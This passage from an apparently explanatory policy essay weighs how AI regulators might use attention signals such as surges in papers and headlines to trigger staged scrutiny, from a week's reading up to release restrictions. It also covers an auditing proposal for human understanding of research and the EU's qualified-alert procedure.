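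Their own proposal requires no forecasting. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, the company would have to stop work on that piece, and any release that depended on it, until they could. After repeated failures, the unit's authority to release anything would be suspended. The trigger is a loss of human understanding, which is harmful whether or not progress is about to speed up, and the response grows with how widespread the failure is. No published safety scheme for frontier AI includes such a requirement, so there is no evidence yet of how often teams would fail or how well companies would tolerate the delay.

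### A closer look, and nothing more

A regulator can respond more cautiously when the evidence is weaker. The scheme below illustrates how this might work.

| Stage | What would prompt it | What the regulator does | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A surge or sudden silence in papers, press or postings | Two people spend a week on the main papers and public test scores | None |
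| Questions | The reading suggests a dangerous capability is near | Consults experts and asks developers for information | Some staff time |
| Testing | The answers are worrying or evasive | Evaluates the models | Access and possible delay |
| Restriction | A measured capability or a real incident | Orders safeguards or limits release | Heavy |

The EU already has legal procedures for everything after the first stage. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page describes a panel of 60 independent experts that can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate. According to the Commission's *Article 90* page, the alert must set out the relevant facts and reasons. An implementing rule, the Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), also requires the support of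 at least a simple majority of members. A chart of rising headlines would not meet these requirements, but it might prompt one of the experts to look into a model.

The worked example shows why a first stage might be worth having. The regulator starts with 23 flagged technologies, and a week's reading would reveal the two that had already jumped. If the readers also dismissed 18 of the 19 false alarms and kept both technologies that were about to jump, three would be left. That is a short enough list for 36 people to examine properly, and the reading would take one person about a year.

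Attention signals have other advantages. Unlike figures for training computation, they do not depend on what developers choose to report. They also cover models that fall below computation thresholds, such as small, specialized biology models. Regulators can learn even from late papers that doctors or lawyers have started relying on a technology. Formal monitoring may also improve on current practice, in which officials read the same headlines as everyone else and nobody records how often those headlines are wrong.

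However, a closer look often does some harm. If news of it leaks, investors may treat it as a sign of trouble, and the company will bear some of the cost of a restriction without any finding against it. Officials who have started looking may also feel pressure to act. Monitoring these signals would tend to direct them to whatever interests journalists and academics, which at the frontier is often last year's model, as the Frontier Lag audit found. A regulator that can demand information from developers may learn more from one direct question than from a year of counting papers. A specialist who reads widely might also notice an important paper, such as either of the two on Go in December 2014, without any alarm.

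False reassurance may be the greater danger. In the example, three of the five jumps come without a warning, because two alarms are late and one jump triggers none. If officials came to treat the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety, they could be worse off than with no monitoring, particularly as companies may not publish the work most worth watching.

On balance, it seems sound to use these signals to prompt a week's reading, as long as the reading takes little effort and nobody relaxes other checks because there has been no alarm. The case for letting them trigger a binding restriction is very weak, since most of the alarms would be wrong, many of the correct ones would be late, and the people affected could change the count at will. A regulator that used the signals to prompt reading should record each alarm on the day it goes off, with the change it expects and a date by which to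 expect it. After a few years it would have its own figures for hits, misses and false alarms, which nobody has yet published for AI.
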